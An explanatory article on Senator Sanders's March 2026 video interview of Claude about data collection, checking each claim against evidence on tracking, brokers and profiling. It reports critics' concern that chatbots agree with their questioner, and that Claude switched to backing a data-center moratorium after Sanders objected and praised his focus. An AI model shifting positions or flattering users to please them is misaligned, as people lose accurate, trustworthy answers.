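# What Claude told Bernie Sanders about data collection and user profiling in March 2026

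## What did Claude tell Sanders about personal data?

On 19 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent United States senator from Vermont, posted a nine-minute video in which he questioned Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, about personal data. Sanders asked how much information AI collects about Americans, why, and what this means for privacy and democracy. Claude answered aloud that companies gather data on people from many sources and use AI to build detailed profiles, that they do this for profit, and that the profiling endangers democracy. Millions of people watched the video, and critics soon objected that a chatbot tends to agree with whoever is questioning it.

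Sanders was 84 and had twice sought the Democratic nomination for president. Much of his earlier work on AI concerned jobs. In a speech in the Congressional Record, available on GovInfo, he cited a report on automation that he had released as ranking member (the senior minority senator) of the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. He had also met researchers who warn about advanced AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as Gizmodo noted the day after the video appeared. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He still discussed privacy, among other themes, in a podcast interview that November, which International Business Times covered in *Sanders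 Sounds Warning Bell On Multifaceted Threats Posed By AI* (2026). On 2 December he called AI a "national emergency", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

A student's post on a university course site, Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, "I spoke to AI agent Claude"* (2026), records the video's title, upload date and channel. Sanders sits at one end of a long, glossy conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand (Carvão, 2026), in a setting that resembles a hearing with one witness. The phone runs Claude's voice mode. In *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI*, published in Inc. on 24 March, Aiello (2026) described a dark room, slightly sinister music and a synthetic voice like a young woman's, and put the views at about 2.6 million. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* ranked the video as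 Sanders's most noteworthy move of the year.

### The model and the companies

Claude is a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce likely and useful continuations. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This repeats over an enormous body of writing. Further training, partly guided by ratings of sample answers, steers the model towards helpful replies. In use, the model builds its answer fragment by fragment, and each fragment depends on all the text already in the conversation, including any instructions that the user never sees (the "system prompt"). In voice mode, the user's questions and the model's answers are spoken. Nothing in the video suggests that Claude looked anything up in the records of Anthropic or any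 other company. Its statements about data collection most likely came from the journalism, research and commentary in its training text, which can be accurate but isn't inside knowledge.

Some people mocked Sanders for calling Claude an "agent." In the AI industry, an agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Claude can work that way, but in the video it only answered questions, so Gizmodo's description of it as a large language model behind a chatbot interface fits better.

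Claude's answers refer to three kinds of company, often calling them all "companies". A data broker collects or buys data on people it usually has no direct dealings with, and sells or licenses the data to others. An ad platform, such as Meta or Google, uses data it holds to sell advertisers access to chosen audiences. For example, an advertiser might pay to reach new parents in Ohio without ever receiving a list of their names. An AI developer builds and offers AI models. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* pointed out that Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and from charging other businesses to connect their software to Claude. The categories overlap. Google and Meta are both ad platforms and AI developers, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, found that such multiproduct companies routinely merge people's chatbot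 conversations with their search queries, purchases and social media activity.

### The questions and answers in order

Sanders opened with "Claude, this is Senator Bernie Sanders", according to RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’*. He then asked how much of "the information that AI collects" is used, and what would surprise Americans about how it is gathered. Claude replied that the answer would probably shock most of them. It said "Companies are collecting data from everywhere" and listed browsing history, location, purchases, searches and "even how long you pause on a web page". Claude said the companies then feed all this into AI systems that build "incredibly detailed profiles". A profile is the set of recorded and inferred facts that a company links to one person, device or household.

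When Claude mentioned pausing, it was describing dwell time, which is how long a person stays on a particular page, post or video. This is easily confused with session length, the duration of a whole visit to a site or app, which Claude did not mention in any published quotation. An advertiser may learn much more from the three minutes a person spent on an article about divorce than from the twenty minutes they spent on the news site overall.

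Sanders also asked what AI collects, but Claude described what companies collect. In its account, AI is used only afterward, to build profiles from data already gathered. That description would fit a supermarket with a loyalty card or a data broker. Whether it fits Anthropic is a separate question, which Techdirt raised as an objection. Several retellings dropped the distinction between AI and companies without saying so. International Business Times UK had Sanders asking how "AI companies" collect data, and Aiello also described "AI companies" as the collectors. Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur whose post Gizmodo reproduced, wrote that Claude "admits" to collecting data on a huge scale itself, but no published quotation from the video contains that admission.

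In its opening answer, as quoted by International Business Times UK, Claude also said that most Americans accept terms of service unread, and that they "have no idea" companies combine their data across thousands of sources. According to *‘You really can’t’*, an article on the popular-culture site The Mary Sue, Claude went on to say that AI uses the profiles to decide which ads a person sees, "what prices you're shown", and what gets priority in a social media feed.

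Retellings described Claude's claim about prices with two terms that mean different things. International Business Times UK wrote of "dynamic pricing", which ordinarily means prices that change with demand or the time of day for all buyers alike. An unsourced overview that Vox Populi printed under *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026) used "surveillance pricing", which means using data about a person to set the price or discount they see. Claude's quoted words fit surveillance pricing, since it said that the profiles decide the prices. Aiello's paraphrase, that companies charge different people different prices for the same products, fits it too. Examples of dynamic pricing, such as an airline raising every fare before Christmas, are therefore not evidence for Claude's claim.

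According to RedState, Sanders then asked, "Why is all of this information being collected? What's the goal here?" Claude replied, "Money, Senator", which became the best-known line of the video, and explained that it is "fundamentally about profit". Sanders chuckled, according to The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI*. Claude also gave a political motive, saying that campaigns use "the same AI and data" to work out which messages will persuade a given person. It added that data brokers buy and sell information about millions of Americans without their knowledge. Data brokers are the only specific kind of company Claude named in the published quotations.

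Asked to say more about democracy, Claude called AI profiling "a real threat". It said profiling makes possible microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to small groups or individuals chosen by data about them, "at a scale that we've never seen before". Campaigns can then find voters by "incredibly specific vulnerabilities", such as financial anxiety, distrust of institutions and social isolation, according to International Business Times UK. The messages exploit those weaknesses, and the wider public never sees them. One voter might get an appeal about protecting jobs while another gets one that stirs up fear of immigration, leaving them "living in different information worlds". Claude concluded that this loss of a shared reality undermines the democratic process. This is largely a causal argument, and any step in it could fail. For example, campaigns might have the data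 and still be poor at persuading anybody with it.

Sanders next asked how people could trust AI companies with their privacy when those companies make money from personal information. Claude accepted the premise. It asked about trusting companies whose "entire business model depends on extracting value from your personal data", and answered, "You really can't." This is its strongest statement about AI developers in the published quotations. The Mary Sue's headline slightly overstated it as a claim that *AI* can't be trusted with data, but the quoted reply is about companies and their incentives.

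​Claude and Sanders also discussed a proposed moratorium on new AI data centers. Claude first preferred strict rules about data, then supported the moratorium after Sanders objected. In its first answer, Claude said Sanders was right that "the speed is outpacing our ability to regulate it", a remark relevant to privacy law.

Claude called privacy "a democracy issue" as well as a personal one, in remarks that The Daily Dot quoted. It said that companies and governments that hold detailed profiles of millions of people "have power over those people in ways most Americans don't fully grasp", and that this "affects whether democracy actually works". Claude had not mentioned governments in its opening answer. Including them changes the claim, because a state that buys or demands commercial data can do things to a person that an advertiser cannot. Claude finished by telling Sanders that "your focus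 on this is so important".

### How firm the record is

Neither Sanders's office nor any news outlet seems to have published a full transcript. Techdirt printed the longest continuous passages, covering the first answer and the data center exchange, and the rest has to come from shorter press quotations. The quotations differ slightly between outlets. Techdirt has data "from everywhere" and "detailed profiles", while The Mary Sue has data "everywhere" and "detailed AI profiles". The extra "AI" slightly changes the meaning, from profiles of people to a special kind of profile, and Techdirt's wording sounds more natural. RedState attributed "What's the goal here?" to Sanders, while Aiello attributed it to Claude. RedState is probably right, because the words complete a question Sanders was already asking.

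Some phrases in circulation did not come from the video. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, had his own conversation with Claude about the Sanders interview to show how easily a questioner can steer such interviews. In it, Claude attributed the words "you really can't trust them" to the Sanders video. That wording is slightly fuller than the answer The Mary Sue reported. Aiello and The Mary Sue added their own background on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Aiello also added the examples of price experiments at the grocery service Instacart and of Meta training AI on public Instagram posts. The New Republic wrote that Claude also described a threat to Americans' jobs, but none of the longer accounts quotes an answer about jobs.

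In November 2026, the videographer Peter Sinclair shared a video of Sanders questioning Claude, hosted at a different YouTube address. His post, *Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security* (Sinclair, 2026), quotes Sanders asking whether there was "anything else" Americans should understand about the threat of AI. That question could have prompted the remarks on privacy and power, but it may equally come from another recording or a re-edited one, so it is safer not to treat it as part of the March conversation.

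Anthropic offers several models under the name Claude, and nobody has confirmed which one answered Sanders. Reddit users whom Aiello quoted thought it was Sonnet, a faster and cheaper model than Opus, which was then the most powerful. Sanders's own description of the video, as Vox Populi reproduced it, mentions only "Anthropic's AI agent Claude". Nobody has confirmed, either, whether his staff had given the model instructions or held an earlier conversation with it. Techdirt saw no sign of either, but viewers would have no way to see one. The video is a nine-minute production with added music, and it may not include the whole exchange. Even a complete recording would show only one set of answers, and a language model can change the wording, and sometimes the substance, of its answer each time it gets the same question.

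Knowing the hidden instructions and what was cut could settle whether Claude shaped its answers to suit Sanders. It hardly matters for judging whether companies really log how long people linger on a page, since nothing typed beforehand changes what the companies do.

Commentators liked the content of Claude's answers more than the method. Schneier (2026), a security expert, wrote in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues." Even critics mostly complained that the answers were old news. RedState found "nothing groundbreaking" in the list of data, and The Daily Dot observed that these facts were public before generative AI. Familiarity is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a claim can circulate for years on the basis of a few early reports, and a model that has learned from those reports will repeat it fluently.

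Outside evidence can help confirm or refute ten of the claims. This section restates them in plain wording, grouped by subject. It leaves out the advice on data centers and the judgment that AI companies deserve no trust, which depends largely on the sixth claim.

1. Companies collect people's browsing history, location, purchases and searches, and measure how long they pause on a web page.
2. Companies combine data from thousands of sources and use AI to build "incredibly detailed" profiles of individuals.
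3. The main purpose is profit, and the profiles decide which ads people see and what their social media feeds put first.
4. The profiles also affect prices, so that different people may see different prices for the same product.
5. Data brokers buy and sell information about millions of Americans without their knowledge.
6. The entire business model of AI companies depends on extracting value from personal data.
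7. Political campaigns use the same data and AI to find the messages that will persuade a particular person.
8. Profiling with AI allows microtargeting on an unprecedented scale, which exploits voters' weaknesses, splits them into separate information worlds and so undermines democracy.
9. Most Americans agree to terms of service without reading them and have no idea how companies combine their data.
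10. AI is moving faster than lawmakers can regulate it.

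## Do companies collect the data Claude listed?

Companies collect all five kinds of data that Claude listed: browsing history, location, purchases, searches and dwell time. Claude's claim can be true even if no single company holds all five. The evidence is strongest for browsing and location. Researchers can watch what a browser sends while a page loads, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has brought several cases over both. Purchase and search records mostly stay inside the companies that create them, so outsiders learn about them from published policies, sales material and occasional lawsuits or leaks.

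### Browsing history

A web page usually draws on several companies' servers. When someone opens a news article, the newspaper's server sends the text and instructions to fetch other items from other companies, such as an advertisement or a script that counts visitors. The browser fetches these automatically, and each request normally identifies the site the person is on. The other company's reply can include a cookie, a small file with an identification number, which the browser stores. If the person later opens a recipe site that uses the same company's script, the browser sends the number back, and the company knows that one browser visited both sites. This is called a "third-party" cookie because the company runs neither site.

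A tracking pixel was originally an invisible image one dot wide, used only to make the browser send such a request. The name is still used for products that are now scripts, like the Meta Pixel, which businesses install so that Meta can learn what visitors do on their sites. Fingerprinting needs no stored file. A script reads common details, such as the fonts, language settings and hardware, and combines them into a pattern that few people share. In canvas fingerprinting, the script makes the browser draw a hidden picture and examines tiny differences in how the device drew it. With the right permission, a browser extension can see more than any of these, because it can read every page its user opens, including pages without trackers.

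Third-party trackers appear on about 75% of web pages, according to the *Privacy* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey. Google's were on 61% of pages and Facebook's on at least 22%. Many of these trackers are analytics tools, which site owners use to see how many people visited and what they read. Analytics tools were on 64% of desktop pages and advertising tools on 15%, so a tracker on a page isn't proof that anyone is using it to build an advertising profile.

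*Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) measured tracking per person instead of per site. It used browsing data from June 2022 for about 1,130 American adults who had agreed to install metering software, and scanned the sites they visited with Blacklight, which checks for seven kinds of tracking. Within the month, 99.6% of the people encountered at least one advertising tracker, which is higher than the 75% for pages because one person opens many pages. Half of them encountered a tracker or third-party cookie in the first 12 hours. The typical person's visits were visible to 242 organizations, and a single organization, usually Google, could see 54% of those visits.

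The scanner worked on only about half of the sites, though these received three quarters of the visits, and it could not examine phone apps. Shen and colleagues also note that they measured which companies could see a visit, and did not confirm what data the companies received or kept. The best evidence of what companies received or kept comes from legal cases in which investigators obtained contracts and data.

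Avast, a maker of antivirus software, provides the clearest example. According to the FTC, Avast collected its users' web searches and page visits from at least 2014, through browser extensions and its antivirus program. It had promised that its products would block tracking. Its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 companies, including advertisers and data brokers, until 2020. Avast said it had removed identifying details, but the data feeds included a unique number for each browser and could include every website visited, with precise times, the type of device and the city. In one contract, Jumpshot promised the advertising group Omnicom every click by half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries, and allowed Omnicom to combine the clicks with data brokers' records on individual users.

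A feed like that holds searches and a rough location as well as browsing, and a buyer could estimate how long someone stayed on a page by subtracting one timestamp from the next. So one company could supply four of the five kinds of data Claude listed, without any connection to AI.

Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. The FTC said its final order also required Avast to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. In early 2025, the FTC emailed 3,690,813 buyers of the software to invite claims. It later paid fewer than 3% of them, sending 103,152 payments of roughly $148 each, or nearly $15.3 million in total.

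People can limit browser tracking more than most other collection on Claude's list. Brave, Firefox and Safari restrict third-party cookies by default. Google planned for years to remove them from Chrome but then decided to keep them (HTTP Archive, 2025, chapter on cookies). Blocking extensions stop many tracking scripts from loading. Some trackers get around these defenses by appearing to be part of the site being visited. Others get the data from the site's own server, and the visitor's browser can't detect that transfer.

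Fingerprinting also works after users delete their cookies, but it is harder to say how common it is. HTTP Archive found the most popular fingerprinting library on 0.59% of mobile sites. Shen and colleagues looked for a behavior rather than a single product, and found canvas fingerprinting on 6% of visits. Some sites use canvas fingerprinting to tell people from bots. By either measure, fingerprinting is much rarer than cookies.

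### Location

A phone works out its location from satellite signals, cell towers, and nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, and apps have to ask permission to use it. An app may contain a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from another company. If someone lets a weather app use their location, an SDK in the app can read it too. The SDK can then send the location to its maker with the time and the phone's advertising identifier, a number that the operating system provides so that advertisers can recognize the device. If the phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office, those locations narrow its owner down to very few people, even without a name.

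The data broker X-Mode, later renamed Outlogic, built its business on such SDKs. The Markup's *Federal Trade Commission Sanctions Location Data Broker X-Mode* (2024) recalled that its reporters had listed 107 outside apps that fed data to the company, including dating apps for LGBTQ+ people. X-Mode also collected data from its own apps, including Drunk Mode, and bought more from other brokers. It sold the results to hundreds of clients, from real estate firms to government contractors. The FTC described one case in which X-Mode gave a clinical research company information about people who had visited certain medical facilities around Columbus, Ohio, and then a pharmacy or infusion center. According to the complaint, reproduced in Clym's *Court Case on X-Mode Social*, X-Mode also licensed ready-made groups of devices under names like "Military Bases" and "Size Inclusive Clothing Stores".

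Other brokers collected location data without putting code in anyone's phone. Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel got theirs from other suppliers, and claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices, according to the FTC. That would be about 17 signals per device per day, enough to trace an ordinary day's movements, though the companies had a reason to overstate their figures. Mobilewalla gathered some of its data from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reported the FTC's allegation that Kochava, a broker in Idaho, had connected precise locations to names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, which would have let its customers identify people without working out who lived where.

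Companies also collect data through cars, which phone settings don't affect. General Motors (GM) collected location and driving behavior through OnStar, its connected-car service, which gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading enrollment process and sold data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes how GM sold names, contact details, locations and driving records to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, from 2020 to 2024, while its privacy policy stated that it didn't. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from these sales nationwide, which is at most a few dollars per vehicle.

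All these cases have now ended in orders or settlements:

| Company | Route of the location data | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode/Outlogic | SDK in other firms' apps, own apps, other brokers | Final FTC order, April 2024 |
| Gravy Analytics/Venntel | Other data suppliers | Final FTC order, January 2025 |
| Mobilewalla | Suppliers and advertising auctions | Final FTC order, January 2025 |
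| General Motors | OnStar in connected cars | Final FTC order, January 2026; $12.75 million California settlement announced in May 2026, subject to court approval |
| Kochava | Mobile devices and other sources | Court order, June 2026 |

The orders against the brokers focus on data about sensitive places. The FTC's final order bars X-Mode from selling data about visits to places such as clinics and churches, and requires it to try to stop its customers from linking the data to LGBTQ+ services or political protests. The FTC imposed a similar ban on Gravy Analytics, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla's order adds a ban on collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them. GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and for 20 years it must generally get drivers' consent before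 collecting such data from their cars.

Kochava held out longest, and the FTC's lawsuit against it lasted nearly four years. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which a federal judge signed on 25 June, runs for ten years. It bars Kochava and a subsidiary from selling data about visits to medical facilities, religious organizations, schools, shelters and military or federal law enforcement sites, unless the person has agreed and the data is used for something they directly asked for. Gravy Analytics' list of sensitive places was longer and included prisons and labor union offices. The law firm Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) described the Kochava settlement as "not groundbreaking" and overtaken by later legal developments.

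These orders still allow brokers to sell location data, such as records of a phone in a supermarket or on an ordinary street, as long as they check that their suppliers obtained consent. The cases were settled, so no court has tested the FTC's account at trial, and Kochava neither admitted nor denied it. But the basic practice isn't in much doubt, because The Markup documented X-Mode's sources before the FTC acted, and brokers advertised the size of their collections.

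Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many apps pass location to brokers today. Phones limit apps' access to data more than they did when the practices in the older cases took place. Pixel Envy's *Lina Khan’s FTC Gets Results Against Data Broker X-Mode* noted that Apple and Google barred apps from including X-Mode's SDK. Both companies' phones let people give an app only their approximate location, or share their location only while they are using the app. Since 2021 Apple has required apps to ask before they read the advertising identifier, and Android users can delete theirs. But these controls depend partly on the honesty of the people who write the code. The FTC alleged that X-Mode lacked the safeguards to honor some Android users' requests to opt out of tracking.

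### Purchases

Purchase records start with the seller. A supermarket customer who scans a loyalty card or types in a phone number links an itemized receipt to an account, where the store can add it to years of earlier receipts. When a customer pays by card, the bank and the card network get less detail. They learn the shop, the amount and the time, but usually not which items the customer bought. An online shop has the full receipt and also knows what the customer looked at but didn't buy.

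Online shops often share sales data with ad platforms. A shop that advertises on Facebook can put the Meta Pixel on its order-confirmation page. When the page loads, the pixel sends Meta the amount of the sale and often the product, and Meta tries to match the sale to a Facebook or Instagram account. This helps the shop see whether its ads are working, and Meta learns what people buy in shops it doesn't own. HTTP Archive found the pixel on 16% of pages, and 94.7% of the people Shen and colleagues studied encountered it within a month. Neither figure shows how many purchases reach Meta, because most of those encounters would have been ordinary page views.

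Large retailers have also built advertising businesses on their own records, an industry known as retail media. Kroger, the largest American supermarket chain, has a data subsidiary that analyzes loyalty-card purchases and an advertising arm that sells brands ads aimed at chosen shoppers. A cereal maker might pay to reach households that usually buy a rival's cereal. Kroger can then check those households' receipts and report how many switched, without handing the receipts over. Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from brands paying for a good position in its own shop.

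In 2024 JPMorgan Chase started a business that lets brands target offers to its roughly 80 million customers based on their spending. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Google had bought access to Mastercard transaction data to tell advertisers whether people who clicked on an ad later bought something in a physical store. Google said encryption kept it from seeing any individual's purchases. Data brokers also hold purchase records. In a 2014 report on nine of them, the FTC found that one had information on 1.4 billion consumer transactions, so brokers were already collecting purchase data on a large scale over a decade ago.

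Most of the evidence on purchases comes from what companies tell investors and advertisers, and these companies gain from exaggerating what they know. But any shop with a loyalty program has to record purchases to award points. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of all purchases that ends up with brokers or ad platforms. Browser and phone settings can stop a pixel from reporting a sale, but the shop still has its own records and can send them to an ad platform directly from its server. Customers can still avoid this tracking by paying cash and not using a loyalty card. American banks must also let customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies, though the rule has many exceptions.

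### Searches

A search engine necessarily receives the query, along with the browser's internet address, a cookie and, if the person has signed in, their account. Many engines also receive each letter as the person types it, so that they can suggest the rest of the query. The engine records which results it showed and which one the person clicked.

The most detailed public description of such a log is in Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision in the US government's antitrust case against Google. It describes an internal Google system called Glue, which records the text of the query, the user's location and type of device, the results shown, and what the user did on the results page, including clicks, hovering and time spent there. Mehta had earlier found that Google handled about nine in ten American searches in 2020, so this log is the most important one for most people in the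 United States.

For accounts opened since June 2020, Google deletes search history after 18 months by default. Holders of older accounts had to turn on automatic deletion themselves. Google also removes part of the IP address from its advertising logs after nine months and the cookie information after 18 months. Search engines such as DuckDuckGo promise not to keep a search history tied to a person, so switching engines is one of the simplest protections on this list.

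Removing names may not protect people if each person's searches stay grouped together. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users for research and replaced their names with numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. AOL took the file down and apologized, but copies still circulate.

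Other companies see less of people's searches than of their browsing. The major search engines encrypt queries and no longer pass the search words to the site a person clicks on, so ordinary trackers on that site don't receive them. Software on the person's own device can still see them, which is how Avast got its users' searches. Search boxes on other websites are less private. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) found that on 0.6% of the sites tested, scripts from google.com sent text to Google as visitors typed it, before they submitted anything. The script responsible was the search box Google provides for other websites. A likely reason for sending the text early is to suggest searches.

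### Dwell time

Claude's list included "even how long you pause on a web page," which a website can measure with event listeners, pieces of code that run when a visitor scrolls, moves the mouse or presses a key, for example. A script records when the page loads and when the visitor scrolls, switches to another tab or leaves. It can subtract the time the tab was hidden and use scroll positions to determine which part of a long article was on the screen. The script then sends the totals to a server.

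Session replay scripts go further by recording mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and sometimes typing, together with the page's changing content, so that the website's owner can play back the visit. Owners mostly use the recordings to find out why customers give up on a form or fail to notice a button. In 2017 Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University studied scripts sold by seven companies and found them on 482 of the 50,000 most popular websites. Their work made session replay widely known because the recordings sometimes included sensitive details. The companies offered tools to black out passwords and card numbers, but these often failed or depended on each website's staff to mark every sensitive field by hand.

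In newer measurements, the tools appear on a much larger share of sites. Munir and colleagues tested 15,000 websites with a browser that logged every listener. Scripts from Microsoft Clarity, a free session-replay tool, were listening on 10.3% of the sites, and scripts from Hotjar, a competitor, on 7.3%. Their sample had a high proportion of popular sites, which may be why HTTP Archive found Clarity on only about 4%. The growth since 2017 is real, but it can't be calculated from these figures because the Princeton study used a different method and covered mostly different companies.

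Basic timing could be far more common than replay. Of the 15,000 sites, 77.5% had listeners for scrolling, and about half had listeners that detect when a visitor switches tabs. Outside companies had installed 81% of all listeners. But many scroll listeners only load the next picture or keep a menu in place, and Munir and colleagues did not count how many sites send reading times to anyone. They did find that at least 3.2% of the sites sent text to an outside company as the visitor typed it, without waiting for a click on "submit", and that on 1.1% of the sites this text included an email address.

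Shen and colleagues found session-recording scripts on about 3% of visits, yet 89.7% of their panel encountered at least one during the month. They also warn that some of these scripts test a site's design or detect bots. A recording made for a shop's designers may never be combined with other data about the visitor, so session recording is better evidence that companies can measure pauses than that they add them to profiles.

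Social media feeds are a stronger example because pauses there directly affect what a person sees next. A phone app can detect which post is on the screen and for how long. Facebook announced in 2015 that it would count the time people spent on a post when ranking their feeds, since many people read with interest but never press "like". TikTok has said that watching a long video to the end is a strong signal for its recommendations. *The Wall Street Journal* tested this in 2021 with more than 100 automated accounts that lingered on and rewatched videos matching their assigned interests. TikTok often identified the interest within a couple of hours. When Twitter, now X, published parts of its ranking code in 2023, the code predicted, among other things, whether a user would open the conversation on each post and stay at least two minutes.

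In September 2024 the FTC published *A Look Behind the Screens*, a staff report on social media and video services. It was based on answers the FTC had ordered from nine companies, including Meta, YouTube, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Amazon's streaming service Twitch, Snap and Reddit. Many of the companies collected large amounts of data on users and people without accounts, tracked activity elsewhere on the internet, and could keep the data indefinitely. Some bought more from data brokers. The companies widely used algorithms and AI on personal data to recommend content, choose advertisements and infer facts about users. The answers mostly described practices in 2019 and 2020, and the report often grouped them without naming the company. It is still the broadest official confirmation of what Claude told Sanders, that platforms log what people do on their services and feed it to automated systems.

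A blocking extension can stop Clarity or Hotjar from loading on a website. It does little against a feed, because the company that runs the app times the viewer itself. Phone permission prompts don't help either, because they cover access to things like location and the camera, and an app needs no permission to time how long its own posts stay on the screen.

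## How are the data turned into profiles, and how accurate are they?

As Claude said, companies use AI to build detailed profiles from the data they collect, but many of the details are wrong. One person's profile can have thousands of entries. When researchers compared data brokers' entries with people's own answers, many brokers could not reliably tell men from women. Companies make mistakes both in matching records to people and in guessing things that no record shows.

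### Matching records to a person

Identity resolution means matching records from different sources to the same person or household. Suppose a shopper, Dana, has a supermarket loyalty card. The supermarket knows her name, email address, home address and purchases. A weather app has sent a broker her phone's advertising identifier and location history, but not her name. A recipe site has let an advertising company put a cookie in her laptop's browser, so that company knows which recipes someone read but not who read them.

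Dana's email address can connect the loyalty card to the cookie, because she used the same address to sign up for the recipe site's newsletter. The supermarket and the advertising company may not want to show each other their lists of addresses, so each puts its list through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same address always produces the same code, so the companies can compare codes and find Dana on both lists. Hashing hides the address from a casual reader, but Dana isn't anonymous, because any company that already has her email address can produce the code and recognize her.

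The phone has no email address attached, but it is at 12 Elm Street most nights, which is also the address on Dana's loyalty card. If Dana lives alone in a house, the match is probably right. If she lives with her husband, the phone may be his, and in an apartment building it may belong to a neighbor. The broker could check whether Dana has logged in to an app on the phone with the same email address.

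People in the industry call a match on an email address "deterministic" and a match on a pattern, such as where a phone is overnight, "probabilistic". They store the connections in a database called an identity graph. Once the three records are joined, Dana's profile covers what she buys, where she goes and what she reads, although no single company collected all of that.

Even deterministic matches are often wrong, since people move, share accounts and give old addresses. Truthset, a company that checks marketing data, studied 3.9 billion hashed email records in 2023. MediaPost's *The Match Game* reported that these records were linked to the right postal address 51% of the time on average, and between 32% and 69% of the time depending on the provider.

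The IP address, the number that identifies a home's internet connection, is a much worse guide. Advertisers often use it to choose which households see an ad on a streaming service. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) compared six data providers' links between IP addresses and homes with the subscriber records of two internet providers and a streaming TV service. On average, 13% of the links to postal addresses were right, and the best provider got 18% right. Links to email addresses were right 16% of the time. In one household that Truthset checked by hand, 9 of the 11 IP addresses on file were wrong.

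Internet providers regularly reassign IP addresses, so a link based on one can become wrong within a month. Some providers also have many homes share one IP address. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* reported in February 2026 that a large American provider had at least half of its households sharing IP addresses in groups of 16.

Truthset and Adstra, an identity resolution company, both earn money from worries about bad data. Adstra's July 2026 study found that 23% of residential IP addresses reached the intended area, according to PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* (2026). But academic researchers with less to gain have also found serious matching errors. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) gave four matching services a list of 100,000 business contacts. They uploaded the list again without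 phone numbers or postal addresses, and with five digits added to every email username. Almost none of the altered records should have matched anyone.

Google, Facebook and one specialist matching firm reported matches for under 1% of the altered list. The other specialist reported 74%, compared with 75% for the real list. Adstra's chief data officer said a firm might do this because vendors compete on how many matches they make, and buyers rarely see how they make them. Google and Facebook have an advantage here because their users log in. They also found fewer people, matching 12% and 20% of the real list.

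### Guessing what the records don't show

Suppose a broker wants to sell a list of people who are likely to move house. Few people tell a broker that they plan to move, so the broker starts with people known to have moved or stayed. It gives a computer model their records from the few months beforehand. The model predicts who moved, compares its predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weight it gives each clue. It might learn to give reading about mortgages much more weight than buying packing tape. The broker then runs the model on everyone else, including Dana, and gets a score for each person.

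The broker picks a cutoff to turn scores into a segment, a labelled group of profiles that advertisers can buy. A lower cutoff produces a bigger list to sell and usually more mistakes. The advertiser typically sees the label "likely to move house" but not Dana's score, so it can't tell a weak guess from a strong one.

Some inferences are cruder. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) describes brokers using rules of thumb as well as machine learning. For example, a broker might assume that someone who visits makeup websites is a woman. Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of the data broker Acxiom, told The Record that "our inferences, all they are, are informed guesses" (*'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*).

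A lookalike audience uses the same method but needs no label. A shop uploads the hashed email addresses of 5,000 good customers to an ad platform, which matches them to user accounts. The platform's model learns how these customers differ from other users, and ranks the other users by how closely they resemble the customers. The shop then pays to advertise to, say, the top 1%. Nobody at the shop or the platform has to know what these people have in common, and a person who asked to see their profile might find no mention of it.

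Such predictions can be accurate when the data are rich and the platform knows whose data they are. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested how well Facebook "likes" could predict the personal traits of roughly 58,000 volunteers. Given one man and one woman, their model correctly identified which was which 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one gay man and one straight man, it did so 88% of the time. The researchers had much better data than a broker's loosely matched cookies, though, because the volunteers had given them both their likes and true answers to train the model on.

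### The labels for sale

The FTC's 2014 report on nine data brokers found that one held over 700 billion pieces of data. The Center for Digital Democracy's *FTC DataBroker Report* highlighted another finding, that one broker had 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014) listed labels including "expectant parent", "diabetes interest" and "urban scramble", a group with many low-income Latino and African American members. FTC chairwoman Edith Ramirez said in the agency's announcement that brokers often know as much about people as their family and friends do, or more (FTC, 2014).

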